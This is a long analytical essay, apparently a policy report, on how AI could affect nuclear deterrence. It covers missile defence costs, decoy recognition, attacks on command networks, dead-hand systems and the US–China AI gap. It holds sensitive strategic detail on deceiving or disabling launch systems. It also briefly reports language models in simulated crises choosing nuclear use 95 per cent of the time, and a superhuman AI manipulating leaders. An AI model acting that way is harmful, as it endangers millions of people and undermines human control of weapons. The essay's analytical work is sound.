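| Guetlein, in Arms Control Association | The Pentagon's own design | $185 billion over 10 years |
| Budget office, in Defense One | National system without space-based interceptors | $448 billion over 20 years |
| Congressional Budget Office | National system with space-based interceptors | $1.2 trillion over 20 years |
| Taxpayers for Common Sense | An expansive system | $3.6 trillion over 20 years |
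| Budget office (2025), in Lamb and Grego | 1,000–2,000 space-based interceptors, against one or two North Korean missiles | $161–542 billion over 20 years |
| American Physical Society, in Lamb and Grego | 40,000 space-based interceptors, against ten North Korean missiles | About $1 trillion to build and launch |

Supporters of the programme expect technology to change these calculations. The Atlantic Council, an American think tank, argues that cheaper launches, better sensors and AI have made a comprehensive shield far more feasible. But analysts cited in *Golden Dome costs driven by interceptors, not launch, analysts say* (Albon, 2025) say that interceptors add more to the cost than launches do.

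Interceptors are the kind of hardware that Pimpale expects AI to make ten times cheaper, but that may not be enough. The space-based layer costs $161 billion to stop two missiles, or about $80 billion each. A tenfold saving would cut that to about $8 billion, which is still far more than a missile costs. The cost per missile stopped would be lower if the missiles were spread out, because interceptors too far from one launch site may be close to another.

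Rivals can also watch a missile defence system being built. Flight tests of Golden Dome's space-based interceptors will not start until 2027, and the system's first stage is due in 2028 and its second in 2035. Russia and China can use those years to add warheads and decoys.

### Where AI helps

Winter-Levy sees three ways AI could improve missile defence. Better software could predict a missile's path and speed up decisions after a launch. Machine learning could combine readings from many sensors to tell warheads from decoys, and new materials could make interceptors lighter and more agile.

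Telling warheads from decoys may matter most for missile defence. Suppose 100 warheads arrive among 900 decoys and each interceptor has an even chance of destroying its target. An object targeted by ten interceptors has about a one in a thousand chance of surviving, so firing ten at every object would give about a 91 per cent chance of stopping all the warheads. That would take 10,000 interceptors, or 1,000 if an AI system could identify the warheads perfectly.

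But the AI must almost never mistake a warhead for a decoy. If it wrongly dismisses one warhead in 100, an attack with 100 warheads will on average get one through, however many interceptors are available, and the chance of stopping all of them is at best 37 per cent.

To reach such accuracy, the system would need large amounts of reliable data about enemy decoys, which the enemy has good reason to hide. Winter-Levy adds that a rival could corrupt the data by manipulating missile tests that it expects the United States to observe. For example, it could give its decoys a distinctive wobble in every test for ten years, then make its real warheads wobble the same way in a war. A system that had learned to ignore wobbling objects would let the warheads through.

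This trick makes it harder for the rival's engineers to find out whether their own weapons work, because they need realistic tests too. The shielded state can rely less on the rival's tests by building replicas and training its AI on the physics of how heavy and light objects spin and cool. But as with a disarming strike, it could not fully test the result in advance.

### Stopping what a first strike missed

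All these estimates concern an enemy that fires first or fires its whole arsenal. In *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence*, Pimpale points out that a state with a strong shield does not need as thorough a first strike. He imagines tens of thousands of interceptors already in orbit to stop the missiles that survive the strike. Strategists call a salvo of these surviving missiles a "ragged retaliation". In *Golden Dome Is Technologically and Financially Infeasible*, Lamb and Grego (2026) list it among the smaller attacks that some experts want to defend against instead of a full Russian or Chinese attack.

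Missile defence and the ability to destroy warheads before launch reinforce each other. Suppose the United States has 900 interceptors, each with an even chance of destroying its target. If Russia fires all 1,796 of its deployed warheads, the interceptors stop about 450 and some 1,350 land. If an American strike first destroys 90 per cent of the warheads, about 180 remain, so the United States can fire five interceptors at each and about six land.

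Decoys undo much of this. If each surviving warhead travels with nine decoys that the shield cannot tell apart from it, there are 1,800 objects and interceptors for only half of them, so about 135 warheads land instead of six. The value of the combination therefore depends heavily on whether AI can identify decoys, which the rival can influence by choosing what to show in tests.

The result also depends on which weapons survive. Mobile launchers scattered across a continent would probably fire at different times and places, which would make their missiles easier for orbiting interceptors to stop. A surviving submarine could launch all its missiles from one place. According to Lamb and Grego, a Russian submarine carries 16 missiles with about 100 warheads. If the number of orbiting interceptors needed grows in proportion to the number of missiles launched together, the Physical Society's figure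 of 40,000 interceptors for ten solid-fuelled missiles implies about 64,000 for a single submarine. The shield therefore does little to reduce an attacker's need to find every submarine.

Glaser (2025), in *The end of MAD?*, introduces a set of journal articles on new technology and retaliatory forces, including one on missile defence, and concludes that American prospects for damage limitation are "poor and declining". This judgement concerns foreseeable technology such as small satellites and machine learning, so it is weaker evidence about a superintelligence that only one side has. Pimpale's objection remains serious in that case, because a leader could hope for tolerable losses even if neither the strike nor the shield were nearly perfect. The leader would, however, be relying on two untested systems at once.

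A limited shield can be dangerous even if its owner never plans to strike. In the example, Russia could land about 1,350 warheads by firing first but only six by waiting, so its leaders would have a strong reason to fire early in a crisis. *One Step Back, Two Steps Forward*, a study of Israeli and American defences, argues that rivals see a credible shield as an attempt to escape deterrence and respond by building more weapons. Golden Dome's first stage is meant to stop surprise attacks on American leaders and attacks by states such as North Korea, not a full Russian salvo. Russian planners would still have to consider how well it would work after an American attack.

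### Torpedoes and weapons already in place

Even a perfect missile defence would not stop a nuclear weapon delivered another way. In the collection by Kreps and colleagues, Fearon argues that a state worried about a disarming strike could smuggle small devices into its adversary's country, or hide nuclear weapons in the oceans or in remote orbits. Winter-Levy adds that submarines could release underwater drones near important ports.

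Russia has already begun to develop one such weapon, Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo that steers itself and can reportedly travel thousands of miles. Submarines could carry it, or Russia could perhaps leave it on the seabed until needed. Fearon links it to Russian worries about American missile defence and to the US withdrawal in 2002 from the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, which had limited both countries' missile defences.

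These weapons are strategically valuable because each requires a different defence. Interceptors in space can't stop a torpedo, and a bomb brought overland would never pass the sensors guarding a harbour. To be safe from all of them, a state would have to watch its coasts, ports, borders and nearby space almost perfectly. If the theory of assured destruction is right, a rival needs only one or two of these routes to stay open to deter it.

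The fallback is less secure than it sounds. Poseidon relies on the sea to hide it, as missile submarines do, so an AI breakthrough in underwater detection could threaten both. A fast torpedo also makes more noise than a slow submarine, and it can reach only targets near water, which puts New York at risk but not Moscow. A state that starts work on such weapons after its missiles have become useless may be too late.

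Another problem with weapons placed in advance is that they cannot deter an enemy that does not know about them. If the rival announces that it has hidden bombs in American cities, the United States will search for them and may treat the announcement as an act of war. If the rival keeps quiet, an American president may order a first strike, believing that no retaliation is possible. A vague hint might deter without revealing a location, but the president could dismiss it as a bluff.

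Bombs hidden abroad would also be hard to keep safe. A missile on a submarine has a trained crew and an officer who answers to the government, while a hidden bomb may be guarded by a few agents or by nobody. Thieves could find it, agents could disobey, and an accident could kill thousands of people in peacetime and look like an attack. A government that knew its rival had hidden bombs in its cities might also blame that rival for a terrorist's bomb. Fearon's greatest worry about AGI is that it will put weapons of mass destruction within reach of small groups, and scattering small nuclear devices around the world would make that danger worse.

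Exotic weapons differ in how much they threaten stability. A torpedo that takes many hours to cross an ocean is of little use for destroying silos or catching a government by surprise, so it is mainly a weapon of retaliation. A bomb already hidden in a capital could kill the leadership without warning. The target government could not tell whether its rival meant the bomb for retaliation or a first strike, so it would have to plan for a first strike.

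## Command networks and autonomous retaliation

A state can hide its weapons perfectly and still be unable to retaliate if nobody can order their use. The state's nuclear command, control and communications network (NC3) is therefore an attractive target for an attacker that cannot find its submarines. The attacker could blind the satellites and radars that detect incoming missiles, so that a government planning to launch on warning would not know to launch. It could also kill or isolate the few people authorized to order a launch, or stop their order from reaching the crews.

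Some governments give one person the authority to order a nuclear launch. Goldstein and Salib note that, as far as the public knows, only the president has this authority in the United States. If AI-guided drones killed the president, the country might be less able to use its arsenal until it was clear who had taken over.

An attack on nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) would help an attacker most as part of a larger strike. Suppose the attacker has a 90 per cent chance of destroying every enemy weapon and, independently, a 90 per cent chance of blocking launch orders to any that survive. Adding the attack on NC3 then cuts the chance of retaliation from 10 per cent to 1 per cent, which might persuade a leader who would otherwise not strike.

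### Bunkers, aircraft and spare channels

Winter-Levy told 80,000 Hours that AI might make it easier to track mobile command posts on land, target airborne ones and attack early-warning satellites. It would help much less against the deepest bunkers. Some are about 700 metres underground and could survive a direct hit from a large nuclear weapon, so knowing their exact location wouldn't help an attacker. But a leader who survived in a bunker would still need antennas or cables to send the order to retaliate, and those are easier to destroy.

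Lalwani added that the curvature of the earth protects airborne command posts by limiting the range at which ground radar can detect them. An aircraft flying at 10 kilometres drops below a ground radar's horizon at a distance of roughly 400 kilometres. Satellites observe from above and have no such limit, so this protection could weaken as surveillance from space improves.

States also send orders over several channels, which use different frequencies and software, and some parts of these channels may use no digital technology. Suppose there are five channels and the attacker has a 90 per cent chance of cutting each one. If the attempts are independent, the chance of cutting all five is only 59 per cent. If all five depend on the same faulty component, a single successful attack could cut them all, so the chance rises to 90 per cent. Five channels built by different engineers in different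 decades are therefore much safer than five copies of the best one.

### The hardest route to assess

Winter-Levy called cyberattack the most plausible way for AI to threaten nuclear command, control, and communications, and the area of greatest uncertainty. He thinks vulnerabilities almost certainly exist, but outsiders cannot inspect these networks, and experts disagree about whether AI will help attackers or defenders more. A state can use its own AI to find and fix flaws. Its nuclear networks are also probably among its best protected, although many of the protections, such as air gaps, are imperfect.

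Malware would probably have to sit inside the network for months or years before the attacker used it. If updates and inspections had a 5 per cent chance of removing it each month, it would have only a 29 per cent chance of lasting two years. The attacker would also need to know on the day of the strike whether the malware was still there. Checking would risk alerting the defender, as would testing the malware on the live network, which is why the attacker could rehearse only on a replica.

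Even successful malware might only delay an order. A delay could be enough against land-based missiles, but submarines can wait much longer. Stefanick calculated that hunting them could take months, so blocking orders for an hour or even a week would help the attacker little. The attacker could block orders for longer by following the cyberattack with nuclear strikes on transmitters and command posts. This would leave the submarines intact but cut off, and whether they fired would depend on what their crews could do without an order.

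### Broken codes and launch orders

AI has recently exposed flaws in codes that experts had trusted for decades. On 5 December 2026, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI announced that they had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. Both made the discovery while testing unreleased models. They named no algorithms and withheld their methods. They said the weaknesses were no immediate threat to the public and did not affect the newer American "post-quantum" standards, which rely on different mathematics.

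Tangermann (2026), in *AI Labs Have Reportedly Made a Breakthrough That Threatens Today’s Encryption*, cites a New York Times report that the affected method is elliptic-curve cryptography, which protects web browsing, messaging and banking apps. In this public-key method, each user keeps a private key and publishes a matching public key. The method is safe only if nobody can calculate the private key from the public one. Someone who could might read secret messages or forge digital signatures.

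The discovery does not show that anyone can interfere with a launch order. Neither company mentioned nuclear systems, and states keep secret how they check that an order is genuine. A crew could check the order without a public key, by comparing it with a random code printed in advance and locked in a safe. Eight letters or digits allow about 2.8 trillion codes, and no mathematical discovery would help an attacker guess the right one.

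Breaking a code is also different from blocking a message. An attacker that wants to prevent retaliation gains little by reading the order to retaliate and has no reason to forge one, but a forged order to stand down would be more useful. Shanahan, in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control*, explains that directing nuclear forces includes terminating an operation and disabling weapons as well as launching them. If a state protected its orders to stand down or disable weapons with a breakable signature, an attacker could try to forge them.

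A less direct danger comes from software updates. Many devices use a digital signature to check that an update comes from the manufacturer, and an attacker who forged the signature could install malware instead. Three days before the companies' announcement, the NSA (2026), the American code-making and code-breaking agency, urged the owners of national security systems to move to post-quantum cryptography faster. It warned that the signatures protecting built-in software may be difficult to replace during a device's lifetime, so some equipment may need new hardware. It also said that adversaries were already collecting encrypted information to decrypt later. An attacker who learned from old messages how a command network worked could build a better replica and rehearse on it.

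The episode is therefore stronger evidence about hidden flaws in general than about launch orders. Elliptic-curve cryptography dates from the 1980s and had these weaknesses from the start, so a long record without a known break is less reassuring when the attacker has better AI. Defenders had some time to respond. Otto (2026) reports in *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* that officials saw no immediate threat, though researchers expected the attacks to improve. According to Tangermann, Anthropic had known of the weakness since at least October, and OpenAI reproduced it in November. But both companies told the American government before the public, and a government that learned of such a flaw first could have kept it secret and used it.

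### Retaliation without a live order

A state that fears losing contact with its forces can decide in advance what they should do. The simplest way is to let more people order a launch. Goldstein and Salib think the United States might do this if it came to fear drone assassinations. An attacker would then have to kill or isolate all of these people, but more people could also start a war without permission.

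Each British missile submarine carries a sealed "letter of last resort" from the prime minister. Lalwani told 80,000 Hours that the commander opens it if he concludes that a nuclear strike has destroyed the country, and that it may contain an instruction to retaliate. An enemy does not know the letter's contents, but the possibility of retaliation may be enough to deter it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the enemy would gain 20 from destroying Britain unpunished and lose 80 if the submarine fired. It should refrain if it thinks the chance of retaliation is above 20 per cent.

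The Soviet Union built a more elaborate system, Perimeter, also called Dead Hand. According to *Delegating Destruction* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2026), once someone switched it on, it monitored radiation, seismic and air-pressure sensors for signs of a nuclear explosion on Soviet territory. If it detected one, it checked the communications link to the leadership and, if that had failed, passed launch authority to a lower-ranking officer in a protected bunker. On this account a person still made the final decision, although Winter-Levy described Perimeter as automatic. The system may still be active in some form.

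Goldstein and Salib imagine states going further and building systems that launch automatically unless someone sends a coded message at regular intervals to cancel the launch. They call such measures extraordinarily dangerous and do not recommend them, but think a government might resort to them if it was frightened enough of a rival's AI. Cutting communications would cause such a system to launch, whereas it would prevent a launch in an ordinary command network.

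A system that launches when cancellation messages stop would also launch if something other than an attack interrupted communications. If a cancellation is due every hour, the system needs 8,760 successful messages a year. If one message in a million fails, the chance of an accidental nuclear launch is about 0.9 per cent a year and 8 per cent over ten years. To reduce the annual chance to one in 10,000, no more than about one message in 88 million could fail. Waiting for several missed messages in a row would help with random faults, but a power failure or a software error could stop them all.

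A longer interval would also leave fewer chances for an accident, and submarines could use an interval of days. But missiles in silos might have to fire within half an hour of an attack, before the enemy's warheads reached them, so their interval would have to be even shorter than an hour. The system is therefore most dangerous when used with silo missiles, which are also the weapons with the greatest need for it.

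The table compares what would happen under each arrangement if the leadership fell silent.

| Arrangement | Result of silence | What an attacker would have to fake | Route to an accident |
|---|---|---|---|
| Live order | No launch | Nothing | A false alarm convinces the leader |
| Letter of last resort | The commander looks for signs that Britain has survived, then may open the letter | Signs of survival | The commander wrongly concludes that Britain is gone |
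| Perimeter | An officer gets launch authority, if sensors have also detected an explosion | A working link, or normal sensor readings | Sensors and link fail together, and the officer trusts the system |
| Launch unless cancelled | Launch | A valid cancellation | A cancellation fails to arrive |

Goldstein and Salib also mention a threat that would need no missiles, so missile defence would be useless against it. A weak state could hide a large stockpile of nuclear weapons in a remote place and threaten to detonate it there, in the hope of causing a nuclear winter. But the cold would kill the state's own people and those of neutral countries, so a rival might doubt that the state would carry out the threat.

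### Do automated threats frighten people more?

A state that has already lost its cities gains nothing by destroying the enemy's, so an attacker might hope the survivors would choose not to retaliate. A machine that retaliates by a fixed rule removes that hope. Schwartz and Horowitz compare building one to throwing the steering wheel out of the car in a game of chicken, where two drivers speed towards each other and the first to swerve loses.

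In their August 2026 article *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot*, Schwartz and Horowitz are more worried about aggressors than defenders. They warn that a country like Russia could automate its nuclear threats to stop others from resisting an invasion. Their evidence comes from three survey experiments in Britain, which they report in full in *Delegating Destruction*.

The experiments describe a Russian invasion of Estonia in 2030. Vladimir Putin threatens to fire at least one nuclear weapon at NATO targets in Europe at the first sign that the alliance is using missiles or strike aircraft against his troops. In one version Putin keeps control of the decision, and in the other an AI system will launch automatically if Russian sensors detect a NATO attack. Participants estimated the chance that Russia would use nuclear weapons if NATO attacked in this way, and said whether Britain should help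 with the attack.

The first experiment, in September 2023, involved 800 members of the public, each of whom read one version. On average, those who read about the automated threat put the chance of nuclear use 12.3 percentage points higher than those who read about the ordinary threat. They were also more likely to strongly oppose crossing Putin's line (20 per cent against 10.9 per cent). But between 42 and 47 per cent still supported crossing it, depending on the version. A second experiment, with about 1,060 people in February 2024, left out the statement that a computer rather than Putin would make the final decision. People again found the automated threat more believable, but the difference in their willingness to back down was no longer statistically significant.

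In the third experiment, in October 2024, 117 members of parliament each read both versions. They were about nine percentage points less likely to support crossing the line when the threat was automated, yet they put the chance of nuclear use at about 39 per cent in both cases. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that the politicians may have been less sure of their estimate for the automated threat, or may have thought backing down from it would be easier to justify. In their August article, they summarise the study as showing that automated threats were more credible and made people more willing to give way, but the politicians' answers support only the second claim.

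The study is weaker evidence about retaliation after a disarming strike. It tests a threat made during an invasion, and participants are told that British and American intelligence have confirmed that the automated system is switched on. A real government would have trouble proving this to its enemies, because a secret computer program is harder to display than a missile and could have a hidden off switch.

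### Accidents, false alarms and pledges

The public in the first experiment also put the chance that Russia would use nuclear weapons by mistake more than 13 percentage points higher when the threat was automated. Members of parliament saw no significant difference, which Schwartz and Horowitz think may reflect greater trust in the testing a country would do before deploying such a system.

The best-known warning comes from 26 September 1983, when a Soviet early-warning system wrongly reported an American nuclear attack. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, judged it a computer error and did not report it to his superiors. A machine programmed to launch on warning might have started a war that night. Perimeter, as Schwartz and Horowitz describe it, would not have launched, because no weapon had exploded and the leadership could still communicate. The case is therefore a stronger argument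 against automating launch on warning than against automating retaliation after a strike has landed.

Keeping a person in charge may not prevent such errors, because automation bias, the tendency to trust machines too much, could lead the next officer in Petrov's position to accept a false alarm. Automated systems can also act too fast for people to correct them, and the destruction of a city cannot be reversed. In the "flash crash" of 2010, trading programs helped wipe about a trillion dollars off the American stock market within minutes, though the market recovered.

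An enemy can also manipulate what the machine detects. A third country or a terrorist group might feed it false evidence of an attack to start a war between two others. AI Frontiers argues that an AI system would have to resist such manipulation before anyone could trust it with nuclear decisions, and that building such resistance has proved very difficult. Such a system would also have no real nuclear wars to learn from. In one study at King's College London, language models managing simulated crises used nuclear weapons 95 per cent of the time. A dead hand doesn't need a language model, though, and Perimeter ran on fixed rules. Such rules are easier to check but may fail in situations their designers did not foresee.

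Several governments have promised to keep people in control. Schwartz and Horowitz count some form of public commitment from the United States, China, Britain and France, but none from Russia. Xi Jinping and Joe Biden agreed in late 2024 that AI should never have the authority to start a nuclear launch, and a US defence law for 2025 calls for keeping a human "in the loop". The Arms Control Association's *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* (2026) calls this principle necessary but insufficient, because states have not agreed on definitions or on ways to hold one another to account. Perimeter might satisfy the principle, since an officer decides whether to launch. A government could also claim that launch-unless-cancelled satisfies it, because a person sends each cancellation, although the missiles would fire without anyone choosing to fire them.

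AI Frontiers argues that such pledges are largely symbolic because no leader would want to hand the launch decision to AI anyway. Elected politicians would face a public outcry, and authoritarian leaders are even less willing to share power. Under Chinese rules, only the chairman of the Central Military Commission, who also heads the Communist Party, can authorize a launch. A study of more than 9,000 Chinese military requests for AI projects found none about nuclear decisions.

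This argument is convincing for a leader who expects to be alive and in contact with the armed forces, but weaker for what happens after the leader's death, when there is no personal control left to protect. British prime ministers already give their instructions in advance, and Soviet leaders approved a system that would pass the decision to an officer they might never have met. Both arrangements kept a person at the end of the chain of command. A government might give up that safeguard if it believed an enemy's AI could find and silence every such person, though nobody has shown that a government has done so.

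### Disabling or deceiving a dead hand

A dead hand deters an enemy only if the enemy knows that it exists, believes that it is switched on and doubts that it can be stopped. Better AI mainly threatens that doubt. An attacker might forge the cancellation message, imitate signals from a leadership that is already dead, or corrupt the sensors so that they register no explosion. It might also fake radio broadcasts from Britain to persuade a submarine commander that the country had survived.

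The attacker would struggle to find out in advance whether any of this worked. A failed attempt to silence an ordinary network may only alert the defender, but a failed attempt to tamper with a dead hand could set it off. In the earlier example, an attacker had a 90 per cent chance of destroying every weapon and a 90 per cent chance of keeping orders from reaching any that survived. If a dead hand cuts the second figure to 50 per cent, the chance of retaliation rises from 1 to 5 per cent. Some leaders would find that risk unacceptable, but those who fear an imminent attack might accept it.

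In the example, even a dead hand that nobody could deceive would leave the chance of retaliation at 10 per cent, because it cannot launch weapons that the first strike has destroyed. A dead hand is most valuable to a state whose weapons are likely to survive but whose leaders are easy to kill or isolate. A state whose launchers are all in known garrisons gains little unless the system fires on warning, which brings back the danger of false alarms.

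A defender with weaker AI than its enemy may do better relying on people than on software. A hacker cannot alter written orders in a submarine's safe, and a commander with days to decide can compare many sources before concluding that the country has been destroyed. To deceive the commander, the enemy would have to fake all of those sources consistently for as long as the submarine stayed hidden.

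## Near-parity in AI between nuclear rivals

A disarming strike is easiest to imagine when the attacker's AI is far better than the defender's, and the United States and China may never be that far apart. If their AI stays roughly level, each can answer the other's gains in finding weapons with its own gains in hiding them, and both remain vulnerable. The argument needs three premises:

1. The rivals' AI stays close.
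2. AI helps the hider at least as much as the seeker.
3. The defender adapts before the attacker is ready.

Equal AI keeps both sides vulnerable to retaliation only if hiding nuclear forces keeps pace with finding them, which is more likely for submarines than for mobile launchers. If AI helped finding far more than hiding, two states with equally good AI could each disarm the other, but only by firing first, so both would be under great pressure to do so in a crisis.

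Fearon argues in the collection by Kreps and colleagues that an AGI capable of great leaps in hacking should also be able to find and disable an enemy's intrusions. If both sides had such an AGI, he writes, "the net impact is not clear".

Parity may help more against the manipulation of leaders, a threat Fearon had no answer to. *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* predicts that a superhuman AI would be very persuasive to a leader who faces it alone. A leader with his own AI advisers would be much safer, because he would trust them more and they would have the advantage of arguing for the truth.

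### How a follower keeps up

A lead in AI is hard to protect because much of AI is information. A trained model is a file of numbers, called weights, and a spy who copies the file has the model. Methods spread through published papers and researchers who change employers. A company can also train its model on a better model's answers, a technique called distillation.

Miles Brundage, an AI policy researcher who wrote another paper for Kreps and colleagues, would like the United States and China to agree on minimum security standards for perhaps the five to ten most capable AI projects. He warns that the alternative to a joint effort at high security may be "shared insecurity". That would help keep the two countries level in AI, but it would also let terrorists and smaller states steal the same models.

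Anyone can download, run and modify open-weight models, the best of which are Chinese. In *What comes next with open models*, published in Interconnects, Nathan Lambert says they have always been 6 to 18 months behind the best closed models, although their makers have much smaller budgets. Some need only a consumer graphics card rather than a large data centre. *Open-weight models*, by the research group Epoch AI, includes a 2025 estimate that these match the best AI from a year or less before.

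Any of these channels could close. Pimpale suspects that the leading laboratories are so close largely because their staff carry secrets from one to another, and he can easily imagine governments stopping this once they treat AI as a matter of national security. Any lead could then keep growing, because the better AI would do more of the research on its successor.

The early nuclear age is a precedent for how far espionage can help a rival catch up. Spies in the American bomb project helped the Soviet Union test its first bomb in 1949, four years after the United States. But the Soviet Union still had to build the reactors and factories, and it took many more years to match the American arsenal.

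### The gap in 2026

The best open-weight models are Chinese, so how far they trail the best closed models is a rough measure of China's lag in AI. Epoch AI found that the gap averaged four months between January and May 2026, about the difference between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. Its October 2025 estimate was around three months, so the gap has been fairly steady.

China's lag is longer in cybersecurity, the skill that matters most for attacks on nuclear command networks. In October 2026 Epoch AI found that GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai, matched the best closed models of six to seven months earlier. Britain's AI Security Institute had tested the previous version, GLM-5.2, and another Chinese model, DeepSeek V4-Pro. According to its *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, they trailed by four to seven months, compared with six to ten through most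 of 2025. CAISI, the American government's AI testing centre, judged GLM-5.2 "significantly less capable" than the strongest closed American models.

A model six months behind can still do a lot of damage. Epoch AI reports that GLM-5.3 turned security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks for roughly $1,000 each, before users had received the fixes.

These comparisons may understate the gap. *How far behind are open models?*, which draws on 17 benchmarks, finds that open models are four to six months behind on public tests but eight to ten months behind on private ones, whose questions developers cannot see. The comparisons also cover only models that companies have released. Anthropic and OpenAI used unreleased models to find weaknesses in internet cryptography, and Chinese companies may be holding back better models too. No public benchmark measures the best AI available to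 each government, which is what matters for nuclear deterrence.

A lag in months is also a poor measure of a lag in ability, which depends on the speed of progress. If AI research accelerated until one month brought as much progress as a year does now, a four-month lag would equal four years of progress at the present rate. Hendrycks and Khoja rely on this possibility when they argue that a small lead could end in sole possession of superintelligence.

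### Similar models, unequal computing power

The United States has a much larger lead in computing power. Huawei's site at Horinger in Inner Mongolia is one of the largest AI data centres in China. Cottier and Bye (2026), in *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, estimate that it has roughly 7 per cent of the capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the largest in the world. They expect Horinger to remain far behind until at least 2028. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* estimates that the site has the computing power of 81,000 H100s, an older Nvidia chip that analysts use as a unit, and projects that this will rise to 141,000 by early 2028.

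China can also use computing power beyond the Horinger site. *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* (2026), an article on the Russian trade site ServerNews, reports, citing the South China Morning Post, that China's remote access to foreign data centres will give it the equivalent of a million H100s in 2026, about twelve times Horinger's capacity, and 2.8 million by the end of 2027. But a government would be reluctant to use computers abroad to plan how to hide its missiles, and it could lose access to those computers in a crisis.

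China's own chip production is a better guide to what it could rely on in a conflict. In *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, Somala and Bye (2026) expect Huawei to produce about one twenty-fifth as much total computing power as Nvidia, and think American export controls make it unlikely to catch up by 2030. Huawei is mainly short of high-bandwidth memory, which feeds data to the chips. According to Epoch AI, even if Huawei smuggled in ten times its domestic supply of this memory in 2028, its output would be only about 11 per cent of Nvidia's.

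The gap in models suggests near-parity, but the gap in computing power suggests a wide American lead. The quality of the best model determines which problems a state's AI can solve, while computing power determines how many copies can work at once and how many experiments researchers can run to improve the next model. Two states could have the same model, stolen or downloaded, while one ran fourteen times as many copies of it.

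Having more copies of an AI helps less when a project needs physical tests, which still take time. Suppose a new decoy would take human engineers eight years of design and analysis and two years of testing at sea. If the leader's AI does the design work 140 times faster than the engineers, and the rival's, with a fourteenth of the copies, does it 10 times faster, the leader finishes in about 2.1 years and the rival in 2.8. The fourteenfold gap in computing puts the rival only about nine months behind. Pimpale himself notes that AI would eventually stop speeding up military research because people could not run the experiments fast enough.

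Computing power would matter more for searching than for hiding, because a seeker must continuously examine images and sound recordings of vast areas, while a hider needs to analyse only its own weapons and their surroundings. It would also matter more if AI took over AI research, because the state with more chips could then pull ahead in models as well. So far this has not happened. Lambert found it surprising that the closed laboratories' advantage in computing had not widened their lead, according to 4o4-ai, a website that summarised his predictions for 2026.

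### Whether rivals can adapt in time

Winter-Levy told 80,000 Hours that he would compare how fast AI progress turns into a military advantage with how fast the threatened states adapt. This test does not depend directly on the size of the AI gap between rivals. If the advantage arrives faster than those states adapt, it opens what he calls a window of vulnerability. Extraordinary AI progress could open one, but so could ordinary progress if the defender's bureaucracy or politics are slow.

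An example with invented numbers shows how such windows open. A leading state acquires a new AI capability in month 0 and needs 36 months to build the sensors and interceptors for a disarming strike, which is within Pimpale's estimate of two to five years. Its rival notices the construction in month 12 and needs another 12 months to deploy countermeasures. In the last row, the leader builds nothing and needs only three months to apply its AI to data it already collects. The rival's leaders don't realise how exposed their weapons are until month 10, when their own AI can do the same analysis.

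| Leader's advance | Rival's position | Leader ready | Rival protected | Window |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New sensors and interceptors | AI 7 months behind | Month 36 | Month 24 | None |
| New sensors and interceptors | AI 36 months behind, and countermeasures need equal AI | Month 36 | Month 48 | 12 months |
| New sensors and interceptors | AI 36 months behind, but countermeasures do not need equal AI | Month 36 | Month 24 | None |
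| Better analysis of existing data | AI 7 months behind | Month 3 | Month 22 | 19 months |

Near-parity in AI shortens but does not eliminate the period in which one state has an advantage over its rival. The longest such period comes from an advance that is invisible and quick to apply. Even then, the leader might not be able to carry out a disarming strike. Better analysis could expose mobile launchers in satellite images but leave submarines hidden, because it cannot find a trace that no sensor recorded. The leader would also have only 19 months to decide whether it trusted an untested system enough to start a nuclear war.

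The leader might also conceal what it is building. Pimpale suggests it could disguise nuclear weapons in orbit as satellites for a data centre in space. If concealment delayed the rival's discovery in the first row from month 12 to month 30, the rival would not be protected until month 42, leaving a six-month window. Pimpale considers secrecy a gamble, because a single spy could reveal the plan and a secret capability brings no advantage until the leader uses it. Building openly might frighten the rival into giving way without a war, but it would also give the rival more time to respond.

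Keeping windows of vulnerability closed creates its own dangers. Winter-Levy described the cycle of measure and countermeasure as a nuclear arms race, with the distrust that brings. Pimpale expects governments to enlarge their arsenals and rely more on launch on warning in response to what they think a rival will be able to do. Two states could therefore remain mutually vulnerable throughout and still face a growing risk of accidental war.

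### When only one side's weapons get cheaper

Pimpale denies the first premise of the parity argument. He thinks it fairly likely that either the United States or China will eventually take a clear lead, though he is very unsure which. He puts the current American lead at seven months and says it could easily reverse, since slower progress would favour China, which has greater industrial capacity. In his scenario, set between 2032 and 2038, the leader's AI can do most programming and routine office work around the clock but need not be superintelligent.

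His argument depends on the cost-exchange ratio, the amount one side must spend to offset each dollar the other spends. In his illustration, a nuclear missile costs $1 million and the interceptor to stop it costs $10 million, so missile defence is uneconomical. AI changes the ratio only if it cuts the two sides' costs by different factors. If the leader's interceptor costs fall by a factor of *a* and the rival's missile costs fall by a factor of *b*, the leader must spend 10*b*/*a* dollars for each dollar its rival spends on missiles. The table assumes one interceptor per missile.

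| Effect of AI | Rival's missile | Leader's interceptor | Leader's cost per $1 of missiles |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $1 million | $10 million | $10 |
| Both sides' costs fall tenfold | $100,000 | $1 million | $10 |
| Leader's fall tenfold, rival's fivefold | $200,000 | $1 million | $5 |
| Only the leader's fall, tenfold | $1 million | $1 million | $1 |
| Only the leader's fall, a hundredfold | $1 million | $100,000 | $0.10 |

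Near-parity in AI leaves the ratio of interceptor costs to missile costs unchanged, however cheap both weapons become. In Pimpale's example of a reversed ratio, interceptors fall a hundredfold in price, from $10 million to $100,000, while missiles stay at $1 million. He forecasts only a tenfold saving for the mid-2030s, which would make interceptors and missiles cost the same. Equal costs would still favour the richer state, and the United States could easily outspend Russia.

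Pimpale's evidence for a tenfold saving comes partly from the accounts of two American rocket companies, Rocket Lab and Firefly Aerospace. Research and development takes 28 to 48 per cent of their spending, and administration, sales and legal work another 21 to 22 per cent. Pimpale thinks AI could do most of this work. Even if AI did all of it for free, the other 31 to 51 per cent of spending would remain, so total costs would fall only two- or threefold. A tenfold saving would also require manufacturing and materials to become three to five times cheaper.

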